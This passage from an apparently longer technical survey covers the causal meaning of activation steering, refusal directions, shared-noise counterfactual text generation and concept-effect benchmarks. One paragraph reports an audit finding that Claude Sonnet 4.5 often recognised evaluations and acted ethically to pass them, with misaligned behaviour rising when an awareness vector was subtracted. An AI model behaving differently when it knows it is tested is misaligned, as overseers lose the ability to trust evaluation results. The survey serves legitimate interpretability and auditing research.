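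Measuring a steering vector's effect on each prompt may not reveal what the vector encodes. Suppose the gap between the logits for refusing and answering is h₁ + h₂, where h₁ encodes how harmful a request is and h₂ how incomplete it is. Adding either (2, 0) or (0, 2) to the activation raises the gap by 2 on every prompt. The two vectors encode different things, but they can't be distinguished by measuring the gap, either on single prompts or on average.

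Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make the argument general. For small α, the logits o respond almost linearly:

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀, then adding any multiple of v₀ to the steering vector v leaves its effect unchanged, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect as v. In experiments on two models and five traits, such as politeness, adding a random vector perpendicular to v changed the average scores by about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered negligible.

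The mathematics is more convincing than this test. The added vectors had length 1, which may be tiny compared with v. The test also compared average scores, so two vectors could appear equivalent even if they affected the model's outputs on different prompts.

Refusal provides better evidence that v need not be unique. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports steering with each of its 11 refusal directions, which typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Half the test prompts were harmful and half benign, and the unsteered models refused 50% of each. In Gemma-2-9B, strong steering along any of the 11 directions raised refusals to at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the benign ones. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as moral judgements or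 short expressions of confusion. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) also found several directions that affect refusal independently of one another. It is therefore hard to defend calling any one of these vectors "the refusal variable".

### Evidence that would narrow the gap

Joshi and colleagues list three kinds of evidence that would make the stronger claim more credible: transfer to new settings, specificity, and sensible composition with other interventions.

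A vector that encodes a concept the model uses should keep working when the prompts change. Tan and colleagues tested this by adding prompt instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompts tended to stay easy to steer with the changed ones (rank correlations were 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), but the vectors had less effect on average. They transferred better between prompts on which the unsteered model already behaved similarly, which is a problem for steering a model towards something it would not normally do.

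Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma models, and tested whether the effects transferred from English prompts to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. The intended effect often transferred, but the replies became less fluent and less relevant to the instruction. Measuring only the intended effect can therefore make a method's transfer look better than it is.

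Specificity means that v changes its target and little else. If v represents refusal, the high refusal rate on benign prompts is consistent with specificity, because increasing refusal should cause refusals everywhere. But that rate is evidence against interpreting v as the model's judgement that a request is harmful. To test specificity, researchers have to measure other behaviours. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected all the others in three models. Similarity between the vectors explained at most 23% of these cross-effects, so researchers have to run the model to check for side effects even when two vectors are nearly perpendicular.

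Composition concerns what happens when a researcher steers with two vectors at once. On a single prompt, four runs suffice to measure the interaction between vectors u and v:

interaction = Y(u and v) − Y(u alone) − Y(v alone) + Y(neither)

If it is zero, the effects add up. Joshi and colleagues consider it an open question when this happens. Additive effects would make steering more predictable, but the effects of real causal variables need not add up, as the product h₁h₂ in the earlier two-unit network illustrates. The more relevant test is whether the combined result matches a causal model of the two concepts. For instance, steering towards refusal and politeness together should produce a polite refusal.

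Failure to steer is weak evidence that a model lacks the information. Billa gave Gemma-2-2B sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," and trained a small neural network to find the next item from the model's activations. The network was right 91% of the time at layer 5, but steering had no effect at layer 13 and worked at layer 24. The information may have been present all along in a form that an added vector could not use, although the trained network may have computed some of the answers itself.

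### When control is enough

Some purposes don't require knowing whether v is a variable in the model's own computation. In a 2025 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues that researchers should judge methods by their success on measurable tasks connected to a safety goal. Nanda (2025) makes the same case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the team's change of direction.

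Their leading example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by its developer, Anthropic. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model was often recognising the tests and choosing the most ethical action to pass. When researchers subtracted a vector for this awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%. An average effect is enough for the auditors' purpose, which was to find out whether they could trust the 0%. They did not have to show that the vector was the model's only representation of being tested, but they did need evidence that it was somewhat specific to that awareness, because subtracting it could also have raised the rate by damaging the model's judgement in general.

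Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if whatever produced it will also operate outside the task. The DeepMind team accepts much of this. In its post, the team warns that researchers can overfit to a test task and advises them to check what happens on different data. The two groups still disagree, mainly about whether to seek theoretical guarantees in advance or find the failures by testing.

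The pragmatic argument removes the need to prove that v represents a concept, but the claim of "reliable control" still needs evidence, and how much depends on the use. For an auditor, a change in how often a behavior occurs across many prompts can be enough. A company that steers its chatbot away from dangerous answers needs the vector to work on each request, and a positive average effect is poor assurance of that if steering has the opposite effect on a third of prompts.

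## Regenerating sampled text with the same random draws

A steered chatbot's replies are usually sampled, so running a prompt again without the steering vector shows only what another reply might look like. To find out what the same reply would have been without the vector, a researcher has to reuse the sampler's random draws. She also has to specify how the sampler turns each draw into a token, because the network determines only how probable each token is. Two samplers can follow the same probabilities and still give different results for what a particular reply would have been.

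### One pair of refusal rates, three answers

Suppose a chatbot refuses a certain prompt 30% of the time without steering and 60% of the time with it. Suppose also that every refusal starts with the token "Sorry" and every answer starts with the token "Sure". If a user gets a refusal with steering on, would the chatbot have answered without steering?

Suppose the sampler draws a whole number from 1 to 100, each equally likely, and outputs the token assigned to that number. If steering raises the probability of "Sorry" from 30% to 60%, then "Sorry" must have 30 of the numbers without steering and 60 with it, but the model's probabilities don't determine which ones.

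- **Same order.** The sampler always gives "Sorry" the lowest numbers, 1 to 30 without steering and 1 to 60 with it. Numbers 1 to 30 bring a refusal either way, so half of the steered refusals would have happened anyway.
- **Unrelated draws.** The steering code itself uses up a random number, which moves every later draw one place along the generator's sequence. The number that picks the token with steering then has nothing to do with the one that would have picked it without. The unsteered chatbot answers 70% of the time, so 70% of the steered refusals would have been answers.
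- **Most probable first.** The sampler gives the lowest numbers to whichever token is more probable. "Sure" has 1 to 70 without steering, which leaves 71 to 100 for "Sorry". With steering, "Sorry" has 1 to 60. No number brings a refusal both times, so every steered refusal would have been an answer.

| Outcomes per 100 draws | Refuses either way | Refuses only with steering | Refuses only without | Answers either way | Steered refusals that needed steering |
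|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same order | 30 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 50% |
| Unrelated draws | 18 | 42 | 12 | 28 | 70% |
| Most probable first | 0 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100% |

Every row has 30 refusals without steering and 60 with it, so no amount of data on refusal rates could distinguish the rows. The causal hierarchy theorem would lead us to expect this.

The last column is the probability of necessity, which is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without its supposed cause, given that both did occur. Lawsuits often turn on it, as *Answering Causal Queries at Layer 3 with DiscoSCMs* (2023) points out, because a court may have to decide whether an injury would have happened without the defendant's act. With X = 1 for steering and Y = 1 for refusal, it is

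PN = P(Y_0 = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

Experiments on rates do limit it. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that dates from 2000, derived the tightest bounds that the data allow. Let p₀ be the refusal rate without steering and p₁ the rate with it. If the researcher decides at random when to steer, the bounds come to

max(0, (p₁ − p₀) / p₁) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p₀) / p₁)

The lower bound holds because at most a fraction p₀ of all draws would have led to a refusal anyway. The upper bound holds because new refusals can only come from draws that would otherwise have given answers. In the example, the lower bound is 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%, and the upper bound is 100% because 0.7 / 0.6 is more than 1. The range would be much narrower if steering raised refusals from 30% to 90%, with the probability of necessity between 67% and 78%. If the chatbot never refused without steering, the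 probability of necessity would be 100%.

These bounds assume nothing about the causal structure. According to *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026), even partial knowledge of the structure can tighten them. Tian and Pearl show that the lower bound is exact if the cause never prevents the outcome. The "same order" sampler meets this condition. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) gives similar bounds for outcomes with more than two values, such as refusal, partial answer and full answer.

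The researcher needs a percentage only if she doesn't know the draw. If she has recorded it and knows the sampler, she can determine what would have happened in that run. With the "same order" sampler, the model would still have refused on a draw of 20 but would have answered on a draw of 45.

### Two ways to turn noise into a token

The "same order" sampler uses inverse-CDF (cumulative distribution function) sampling. It lays the tokens end to end along a line from 0 to 1, gives each a length equal to its probability, and picks the token at a random point on the line. With two tokens in a fixed order, steering moves a single boundary, so draws can only change in one direction. With more tokens, the order also affects how draws change.

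Suppose the chatbot has a third possible opening, "Here", as in "Here are the lyrics", and the probabilities are 20% for "Sure", 30% for "Sorry" and 50% for "Here" without steering, and 35%, 60% and 5% with it. If the order is "Sorry", "Sure", "Here", then "Sorry" covers numbers 1–30 without steering and 1–60 with it, and the probability of necessity is 50%, as before. If the order is "Sure", "Sorry", "Here", then "Sorry" covers 21–50 without steering and 36–95 with it. Only 15 numbers (36–50) produce a refusal both times, so 45 of the 60 steered refusals, or 75%, would not have happened without the vector. The probability of necessity therefore depends on the order in which the tokens are listed, which is not a fact about refusal.

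Gumbel-max sampling avoids the list. The sampler gives every token its own random number and picks the token with the highest total:

token = argmax_i (z_i / T + g_i),  where g_i = −log(−log u_i)

Here z_i is the token's logit, T is the temperature, and u_i is a random number between 0 and 1. The double logarithm gives the noise g_i a Gumbel distribution, which makes the chance of selecting each token exactly equal to its probability under the model.

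If "Sorry" and "Sure" are the only options and the temperature is 1, "Sorry" is sampled when the noise difference g_Sorry − g_Sure exceeds the logit difference z_Sure − z_Sorry. This threshold is log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, without steering and log(0.4 / 0.6), or about −0.41, with it. Noise that exceeds the higher threshold also exceeds the lower one, so every draw that produces a refusal without steering also produces one with steering. Steering raises the refusal probability from 30% to 60%, so half of the steered refusals would not have occurred without it, and the probability of necessity is 50%.

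For more than two tokens, Gumbel-max has a property called counterfactual stability. Let p be the probabilities on the original run and q those after the change. A token t′ can replace the original token t only if its probability was multiplied by a larger factor, which means q_t′ / p_t′ > q_t / p_t. In the example with three openings, steering multiplies the probability of "Sorry" by 2, "Sure" by 1.75 and "Here" by 0.1, so under Gumbel-max an unsteered "Sorry" always stays "Sorry". The inverse-CDF sampler with "Sure" first breaks this rule by turning "Sorry" into "Sure" when the number drawn is 21 to 35.

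| Sampler | Steered refusals that needed steering | Draws that give a different token |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse CDF: "Sorry", "Sure", "Here" | 50% | 65% |
| Inverse CDF: "Sure", "Sorry", "Here" | 75% | 60% |
| Gumbel-max | 50% | 46% |
| Unrelated draws | 70% | 72.5% |

At least 45% of the draws must give a different token here, however the sampler works. This minimum is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. Gumbel-max comes close to it, so it tends to show the smallest differences between the original text and the counterfactual one. This makes it attractive for seeing what an intervention had to change, but a real sampler might have changed more.

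### Is Gumbel-max the right choice?

Ravfogel and colleagues, in the paper that criticised the field's loose use of Pearl's terms, justify using Gumbel noise with a theory of human choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. In this theory, a person gives each option a fixed value plus random noise and chooses the one with the highest total. Suppose a language model's sampler chooses tokens this way, with independent noise from one common distribution. If there are more than two tokens and the sampler must reproduce the model's softmax probabilities, the noise has to be Gumbel noise. Each pairing of an intervention with an observed text then has a single counterfactual distribution.

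The theorem doesn't show that a sampler must work this way, since an inverse-CDF sampler reproduces the same probabilities without separate noise for each token. Ravfogel and colleagues accept this and say that their choice follows precedent. Counterfactual stability doesn't single out Gumbel-max either, because other stable mechanisms exist. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) also reports a criticism by Haugh and Singal, who found that stability sometimes permits the counterfactuals it was meant to exclude and argued that its use needs a justification from the field where it is applied.

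Stability holds for each token, but not necessarily for a whole reply. If steering changes an early word, the model continues from a different text, and a reply that would have ended in a refusal may end in an answer, even if the vector raises the refusal rate overall. The 50% in the example is therefore correct only if the first token determines whether the model refuses. For longer replies, a researcher would have to generate many pairs of steered and unsteered replies with shared noise and count how often steering changes the outcome.

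### Inferring the draws behind a finished text

Usually nobody has recorded the noise, and a researcher has only the text. She can still work out which noise could have produced it, which is Pearl's abduction step. Ravfogel and colleagues do this at each position in the text as follows:

1. Draw a value for the winning total, meaning the logit plus the noise of the token that appears in the text. It comes from a Gumbel distribution shifted by log Σ_j exp(z_j), which is the distribution of the highest total.
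2. Draw a total for every other token from that token's own Gumbel distribution, cut off at the winning total.
3. Subtract the logits. What remains is a noise value for each token.

The altered model then generates a new text using this noise. Many sets of noise would have produced the same original text, so the procedure gives one sample from a range of possible counterfactuals.

Versions of the paper differ on the first step. One draws the winning token's noise from the ordinary Gumbel distribution, ignoring the fact that the token won. An improbable token needs unusually high noise to win, so this gives it too small a lead over the others, and the counterfactual text will diverge from the original too easily.

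The experiments used three methods to alter GPT2-XL (the largest GPT-2 model) and LLaMA3-8b. MEMIT, a knowledge-editing method, changed GPT2-XL's weights to make it place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris, or koalas in New Zealand instead of Australia. Steering shifted activations towards truthfulness or from male to female. Instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of following instructions, turned LLaMA3-8b into its chat version.

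To look for side effects, the team had the original model continue the first five words of random Wikipedia sentences by up to 25 tokens. They collected 500 continuations for each pair of original and altered models, then generated the counterfactual versions. Few of the sentences were about museums, koalas or gender, so an intervention that changed only its target should have left nearly all the continuations unchanged.

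In the version of the paper with the shortcut, the opening that the two texts shared typically made up about 50% of the text for MEMIT, 30% for steering and 24% for instruction tuning. A single changed word can cut the shared opening short even if the rest of the text hardly changes, so the team also measured similarity in meaning by comparing vectors that another language model computed for the two texts. The cosine similarity was 0.976 and 0.986 for the two MEMIT edits and about 0.86 to 0.87 for the other interventions. The shortcut may make the side effects look larger than they were. But even with the shortcut, an edit that did not change the logits would have reproduced every text exactly, so the MEMIT edits did affect unrelated text.

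In the paper's random sample of outputs, four of the five continuations stayed the same under each MEMIT edit. In one of the exceptions, GPT2-XL had described *Naarda plenirena* as a species native to "south-eastern Mexico and northern Central America", but after the edit about koalas it wrote "south-eastern Switzerland and northern Italy". If the team had used new random draws, they could not have told whether the edit was responsible, since the unedited model might also have named Switzerland on another try. Because both runs used the same random draws, the edit must have changed the logits enough to alter this output, provided that the sampler works as assumed.

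### Counterfactuals on the subject of the edit

The team generated 75 sentences in which the original GPT2-XL placed the Louvre in Paris. In the counterfactual versions, the edited model named Rome in 54.6% of them and Paris in 45.4%.

The 54.6% measures how often these particular sentences would have come out differently, not the edit's general success rate. The team had kept only sentences that mentioned Paris, and the noise behind those sentences tended to favour "Paris". Suppose the original model says Paris 80% of the time and the edited model 40%, with Rome the only alternative. In 100 draws, the original model gives Paris 80 times, and under Gumbel-max the edited model still gives Paris in 40 of those 80. So the edited model says Rome 60% of the time in general, but in only 50% of the counterfactuals. Three of the 13 prompts also contained the word "Paris" already, which may have kept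 Paris in some continuations.

Gender steering gave similarly mixed results. The team steered 500 short biographies that LLaMA3 had originally continued with male pronouns. Of the counterfactual continuations, 52.2% had only female pronouns, 23.2% had only male ones, 16.6% had both and 7.6% had none. Other details changed too. One professor taught marketing, entrepreneurship and management in the original but early childhood education in the counterfactual. The researchers suggest that the steering vector's training data or the model's own biases may be the cause, and that one female pronoun can make the rest of the original text less probable.

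### Recording the draws instead

Chatzi and colleagues avoid having to infer the noise by keeping it from the original run. Storing the noise itself would take one number for every token in the vocabulary at every position, so they save the state of the random number generator at each position and use it to produce the same noise again. Their interventions change a word in the output and leave the network unchanged.

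In their main illustration, Llama 3 8B-Instruct writes a story about Captain Lyra, who reaches a golden island after years at sea and loses everything. The researchers rename her Maeve in the first sentence and regenerate the rest. With fresh draws, the story diverges after a few words. With the original draws, the next sentence is identical, but the story then diverges, and Maeve is eventually reunited with a lost love named Eamon. The new name changed the plot on this run because it shifted the model's probabilities slightly, and one of those shifts was enough to change a word.

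A larger test used 2,000 questions from real users and two models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. The researchers replaced one random token in the first half of each answer and, separately, one in the second half. Text regenerated with the original draws stayed closer to the original answer than text regenerated with fresh draws. This remained true when sampling was limited to the most probable tokens, a common practice under which stability is no longer guaranteed. Gumbel-max should produce this closeness, so the result confirms that the method works as designed, but it isn't evidence that the counterfactuals are the right ones.

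They also had the models invent census records and then changed each fictional person's sex. In Llama's records, men and women had the same median income. Yet most of the men would have earned the same or less as women, and most of the women the same or more as men. This effect did not show in the medians because the invented men and women also differed in other ways. A researcher could have found the average effect of sex by changing it and sampling many times with fresh draws. Reusing the same draws adds a comparison for each person, which depends on the Gumbel-max assumption.

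### When the same token means something else

A method that favours the original token can go wrong if the token's meaning depends on the situation. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text game in which a model's character meets a bear. Option 1 is to face the bear, option 2 is to hide and option 3 is to run, and the model picks 2. If the character had instead met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion and the other two are cautious, the method would still favour option 2, even though the model chose to hide from the bear.

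Suppose the model gives options 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30% with the bear, and 50%, 20% and 30% with the lion. Option 2 is hiding in the bear version and facing the animal in the lion version. With fresh draws, the character faces the lion 20% of the time. Under Gumbel-max, every draw that picks 2 with the lion also picks 2 with the bear, so the character faces the lion on a third of the draws on which it hid from the bear. Evidence that the character is cautious therefore makes a reckless choice more likely, only because both choices are numbered 2.

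Pona and colleagues write that token-level counterfactuals always raise the probability of the observed token. This is true of Gumbel-max, the sampler they target, but not of every sampler. In the earlier example, where the tokens are ordered "Sorry", "Sure", "Here", a draw that gave "Sure" without steering never gives "Sure" when the same draw is reused with steering.

Something similar may explain an odd sentence in the gender experiment of Ravfogel and colleagues, where the counterfactual biography of a chemist reads "She received his B.S. in chemistry". The noise at the position of "his" had favoured that word, and could have kept it there even after the pronoun before it changed. Noise is also tied to positions in the text rather than to words or ideas. If the altered reply has one extra word near the start, every later word is sampled with noise that affected a different part of the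 original reply.

As an alternative, Pona and colleagues introduce a variable for the meaning of an action, such as whether it is cautious. They infer the noise behind this variable from the original run, work out its counterfactual value, and then choose an action that fits. In the game, the probabilities of the cautious options total 90% with the bear and 80% with the lion. If replacing the bear with the lion can only make a character less cautious, a character who hid from the bear faces the lion in (90 − 80) / 90, or about 11%, of cases.

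The researchers tested the method on a set of text games, short biographies and Reddit comments. It preserved meaning better than the token-level method, as expected, since it was built to do so. An expert or another language model must choose the variable, and a different choice would give a different answer. For example, a variable for whether the character stays still would treat hiding from the bear differently from running. The researchers describe the result as applying to a group of similar actions, not to an individual one. The method suits questions about what an agent with this disposition would have done, but it can't show what this program would have printed with the same draws.

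### The real sampler or an assumed one

If a company has the sampler's code and a record of the random draws, the sampler is part of the causal model, like the network's layers. The company can find the counterfactual output by switching off the steering vector and replaying the draws, without a theory of human choice. If the code sorts tokens by probability before drawing, the counterfactual for that chatbot depends on the sorting, even if this seems unnatural. Another company could run the same network with a different sampler and get identical refusal rates but the opposite answer about a particular draw.

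The code may use Gumbel-max without mentioning Gumbel noise. For example, it may divide each token's probability by a random number from an exponential distribution and pick the token with the largest result. This is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise to the log probabilities, because the negative logarithm of an exponential random number is Gumbel noise. The two methods agree on every counterfactual, although their random numbers differ. Chen and Du make the general point that answering all counterfactual questions doesn't require recovering the outside factors exactly.

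If the program uses Gumbel-max sampling but nobody saved the noise, abduction gives a probability for what that program would have written. The claim is weaker if the sampler is unknown. Ravfogel and colleagues say their original sentences came from multinomial sampling, which specifies the token probabilities but not the mechanism used to draw tokens. Strictly, their counterfactuals describe a Gumbel-max sampler attached to the same network. They are still useful for comparing interventions, since the same sampler is assumed for each one. But they may not tell a user whether the chatbot would have given her the lyrics, because that depends on the sampler that produced her response.

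A researcher who can't find out how that sampler worked can report the bounds, 50 to 100% in the first example, or repeat the analysis with several samplers and see whether the conclusion holds. She can also report the change in the token probabilities on a fixed text, which doesn't depend on the sampler. That change is the network's whole contribution to the next token, and the rest of the counterfactual comes from how the sampler uses its noise.

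### Seeds and rounding errors

A seed is the number from which a random number generator starts, and the same seed always gives the same sequence of random numbers. Two runs with the same seed can still use different draws at the same position in the text, as Chatzi and colleagues explain for their experiments. To regenerate a story from its second sentence, they feed the model the first sentence as input. A generator that restarts from its seed would then use the draw for the story's first word on the first word of the second sentence. All later draws would also be out of place, and the comparison would resemble the "unrelated draws" row of the first table. Saving the generator's state at each position solves this. Steering code should take any random numbers it needs from a separate generator, so that it doesn't shift the draws used for the text.

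Even correctly aligned draws may not reproduce a reply, because a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order, and rounding can then change the logits. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

Rounding errors are tiny, but they can change which token is sampled when there is a near-tie. In Gumbel-max sampling, a near-tie occurs when the sums of logit and noise for two tokens are almost equal. In inverse-CDF sampling, it occurs when the random point lies very close to a boundary between tokens. Near-ties may be rare for any one token but still common in long replies. If rounding changed one token in 1,000, about 39% of 500-token replies would contain at least one change (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). Ravfogel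 and colleagues ran their models at 32-bit precision, which makes rounding errors smaller than in the 16-bit formats many systems use but doesn't remove them.

A researcher can check whether rounding changes the text by replaying the original run with its recorded draws and the steering strength set to zero. If the original text comes back word for word every time, she can attribute a difference in the steered run to the vector. If it comes back in only 90 of 100 attempts, rounding is another factor she hasn't held fixed, and a single steered reply that differs from the original doesn't show that the vector changed it. She would then have to repeat both the steered and unsteered replays and compare how often each gives a refusal. The result is a probability for this set of draws rather than a yes or no. People who study a chatbot only through its public interface generally can't run this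 check because they have neither the recorded draws nor control over the machine.

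## Counterfactual texts from a known process of writing

Editing a model's activations cannot show how the model would have judged a person's text if something about the person or their situation had been different before they wrote it. The outside factors in this question are the writer's other circumstances, which nobody records the way a company can record every random draw behind a chatbot's reply. To hold them fixed, a researcher needs an account of how the text came about.

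### The effect of a concept on a verdict

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, describe the writing of restaurant reviews as a causal process. A state of the world u, such as one diner's evening out, gives each concept a value, for example good or bad food. The concepts and u together produce a review x_u, and a model f turns the review into a probability for each star rating. If a concept C changes from c to c′, one can ask about two effects:

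- causal concept effect: CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]
- individual causal concept effect: ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′, U = u)] − f(x_u)

The causal concept effect is on the intervention rung because both of its averages are taken over newly sampled diners. The individual effect holds fixed the circumstances u that produced one actual review, which puts it on the counterfactual rung. Its formula still includes an average because u may not determine everything, such as the diner's choice of words. If u does determine everything, only one altered review is possible, so the average is unnecessary.

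### Reviews that people rewrote

We can't observe what a diner would have written about the same evening with worse food, so Abraham and colleagues paid crowdworkers to imagine it. They took 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and asked the workers to change what each said about the food, service, ambiance or noise, while keeping everything else constant. A worker might change "excellent lobster" to "terrible lobster", or remove the mention of lobster. The originals and edits together made 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled each text, and for 99% of the edits, a majority agreed on a label that matched the intended change.

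Subtracting the model's output on one version from its output on the other then gives an estimate of the individual effect. When the food changed from bad to good, a BERT model's predicted rating rose by 1.90 stars on average, and human ratings rose by 1.84. When the service changed from bad to good, the predicted rating rose by 1.42 stars and human ratings by 0.98.

The dataset's main purpose was to test methods that estimate such effects without seeing the edited texts. Abraham and colleagues compared six of these methods with a simple baseline, which uses another diner's review with the desired labels in place of the edited one. No method clearly beat the baseline. INLP, the erasure method, tied with it on the direction of the effects but not on their size.

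*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* points out that researchers never observe the true counterfactual text, and that a human editor can only approximate it. A diner who had been served terrible lobster might have been less forgiving about the waiter, or have written twice as much, but the editor leaves the rest of the review alone. Some editors also changed too much. One replaced a remark that a place was basically a hotel restaurant with a remark that it was extremely loud, which removed the mention of the hotel. In 176 pairs of edits that had the same starting review and goal, the final ratings usually differed by at most one star. A one-star difference is modest, but it is larger than the average effect of changing the noise level from bad to good, which raised human ratings by 0.72 stars.

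### Inventing the writers

Joshi and colleagues argue that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, get that control by inventing the writers. They specify a full structural causal model of who writes what, and a language model, GPT-4o, does the writing. There are three datasets:

| Dataset | Text | What the judging model predicts | Pairs of texts |
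|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection | A post asking for medical advice | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 |
| CV screening | A job applicant's personal statement | Quality of the applicant, in three grades | 998 |
| Workplace violence | An interview between a nurse and a personnel officer | No violence, verbal violence or physical violence | 1,317 |

An equation sets each concept's value from the values of its causes and random noise. GPT-4o receives these values but not the causal graph. It also receives a persona, which is a few facts about the writer's life, and a template, which sets the structure of the text. For the CVs, Toker and colleagues derived 1,235 templates from real personal statements and had Gemini 1.5 Pro invent 990 personas. The templates and personas make the texts varied and more lifelike, and they count as outside factors, as the noise does.

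Toker and colleagues follow Pearl's three steps to make a counterfactual text. The first step, abduction, is trivial because they recorded the noise, the persona and the template. They then set one concept to a new value, recompute everything that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again at temperature 0. In one of their examples, a male nurse in a psychiatric department becomes a female nurse in intensive care, because a nurse's gender affects their department in this causal model. The nurse's age, race and years of experience stay the same.

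### One applicant, two answers

The CV equations show how much it matters whether a change carries through to its effects. Education has four levels, from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate), and its equation is

E = round(0.4 (R + A + G) + ε_E), limited to the range 0 to 3

R, A and G are codes for race, age group and gender (0 for female, 1 for male), and ε_E is the noise. A white woman aged 33 to 44 has R = 2 and A = 1. If her noise is 0.2, her total is 1.4, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. Changing G to 1 and keeping the same noise raises the total to 1.8, which rounds to 2, a master's degree.

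Education is then used in the other equations. Work experience is round(0.5A + 0.3E + ε_W), so with noise of 0.5 it rises from level 1 to level 2. Certificate status is round(0.15(E + W) + ε_C), so with noise of 0.1 it changes from no to yes. With suitable noise, the applicant's socioeconomic status and volunteering do not change.

Suppose the screening model recommends an applicant with probability 0.10 + 0.15E + 0.10W + 0.10C − 0.05G, where C is 1 for an applicant with certificates. The model is invented, and the last term slightly lowers the probability for men.

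| | Original | Only the stated gender changed | Gender changed, effects followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Female | Male | Male |
| Education | Bachelor's | Bachelor's | Master's |
| Experience | 6–10 years | 6–10 years | 11–25 years |
| Certificates | No | No | Yes |
| Probability of recommendation | 35% | 30% | 65% |

Changing the words that mention her gender lowers her chances by 5 points, which is the direct effect of gender. Changing her gender in the process that produced the statement raises them by 30 points, which is the total effect, including effects through education and its consequences. This resembles the mediation analysis of GPT-2, but the mediators are facts about the applicant's life instead of neurons.

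Both numbers are correct. An employer who wants to know whether the software penalises men needs the direct effect, while an applicant who wants to know whether she would have done better as a man needs the total effect. *LIBERTy* measures total effects. The edits in *CEBaB* come closer to measuring direct effects, because the workers had to leave the other aspects unchanged.

The example also shows why the recorded noise is useful. If a researcher knew only that this woman had a bachelor's degree, her noise could be anything from −0.7 to just under 0.3. As a man she would have had a master's only if her noise was at least −0.1, so the researcher could give only the probability of a master's.

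### How well explanation methods recover the effects

Toker and colleagues explained the predictions of five models. They trained three small ones, DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5, on 1,500 texts from each dataset, and gave the other two, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o, only instructions. All five models are old as of late 2026.

They tested eight explanation methods from four families:

- Generated counterfactuals: Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrites the text to reflect the new value of the concept.
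- Matching: a program finds existing texts that have the new value and otherwise resemble the original, and compares the model's outputs. Five versions measure resemblance differently.
- Erasure: LEACE removes the concept from the model's activations.
- Attribution: ConceptSHAP gives each concept a share of the credit for the model's performance.

Error distance, one of two scores used to measure success, averages three measures of how far the estimated effect is from the true one: the cosine distance, the straight-line distance, and the difference in length. An effect is a vector of changes in probability, one for each possible verdict. Suppose the true effect is (−0.2, 0, +0.2) and a method estimates (−0.1, 0, +0.1). The cosine distance is 0 because the direction is exactly right. The straight-line distance and the difference in length are both 0.14, so the error distance is about 0.09.

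Order-faithfulness is the share of comparisons in which the method correctly ranks two concept changes by how much they raise a verdict's probability. Guessing would score about 0.5 if there were no ties. The measure suits methods whose scores have no natural unit.

| Method | Error distance (0 is best) | Order-faithfulness (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, with an encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
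| Matching, by predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching, by predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, by general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, with an encoder not trained on the task | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasure (disease posts and the three trained models only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

ConceptSHAP only ranks concepts across a whole dataset. It ordered fewer than half of the concept pairs correctly, compared with roughly 80 to 90% for the best matching method.

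The winning method's lead comes partly from the similarity between its encoder and one of the models being explained. The encoder is a DeBERTa model trained to predict the same verdicts, and the method's error is only 0.16 when the model to be explained is also a trained DeBERTa. For GPT-4o the error is 0.48, not much lower than with the other kinds of matching.

Generated counterfactuals did poorly, although they had been the best method on *CEBaB*. Toker and colleagues think the method did well there because language models and crowdworkers both change as few words as possible, so the test rewarded imitation of human editing. In the new datasets, changing a concept may alter half a life story, and Gemini has to predict how. The prompt listed the concepts that might change as a result and those that had to stay fixed. Toker and colleagues call this the best of the four prompts they tried,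 although in their table another prompt did slightly better (an error of 0.54 against 0.57). The choice of prompt makes too little difference to explain the gap between generated counterfactuals and the best matching method.

### Low sensitivity to race, gender and age

Toker and colleagues use the same pairs of texts to measure how strongly each model responds to a concept. They add up the absolute changes in probability over all the verdicts, average over texts, and compare the result with the concept's true effect on the outcome in the causal model. The disease posts have no true effect to compare with, because there the disease causes the symptoms rather than the reverse.

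| Concept changed | Trained Qwen-2.5 | Llama-3.1 | GPT-4o | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence: race | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
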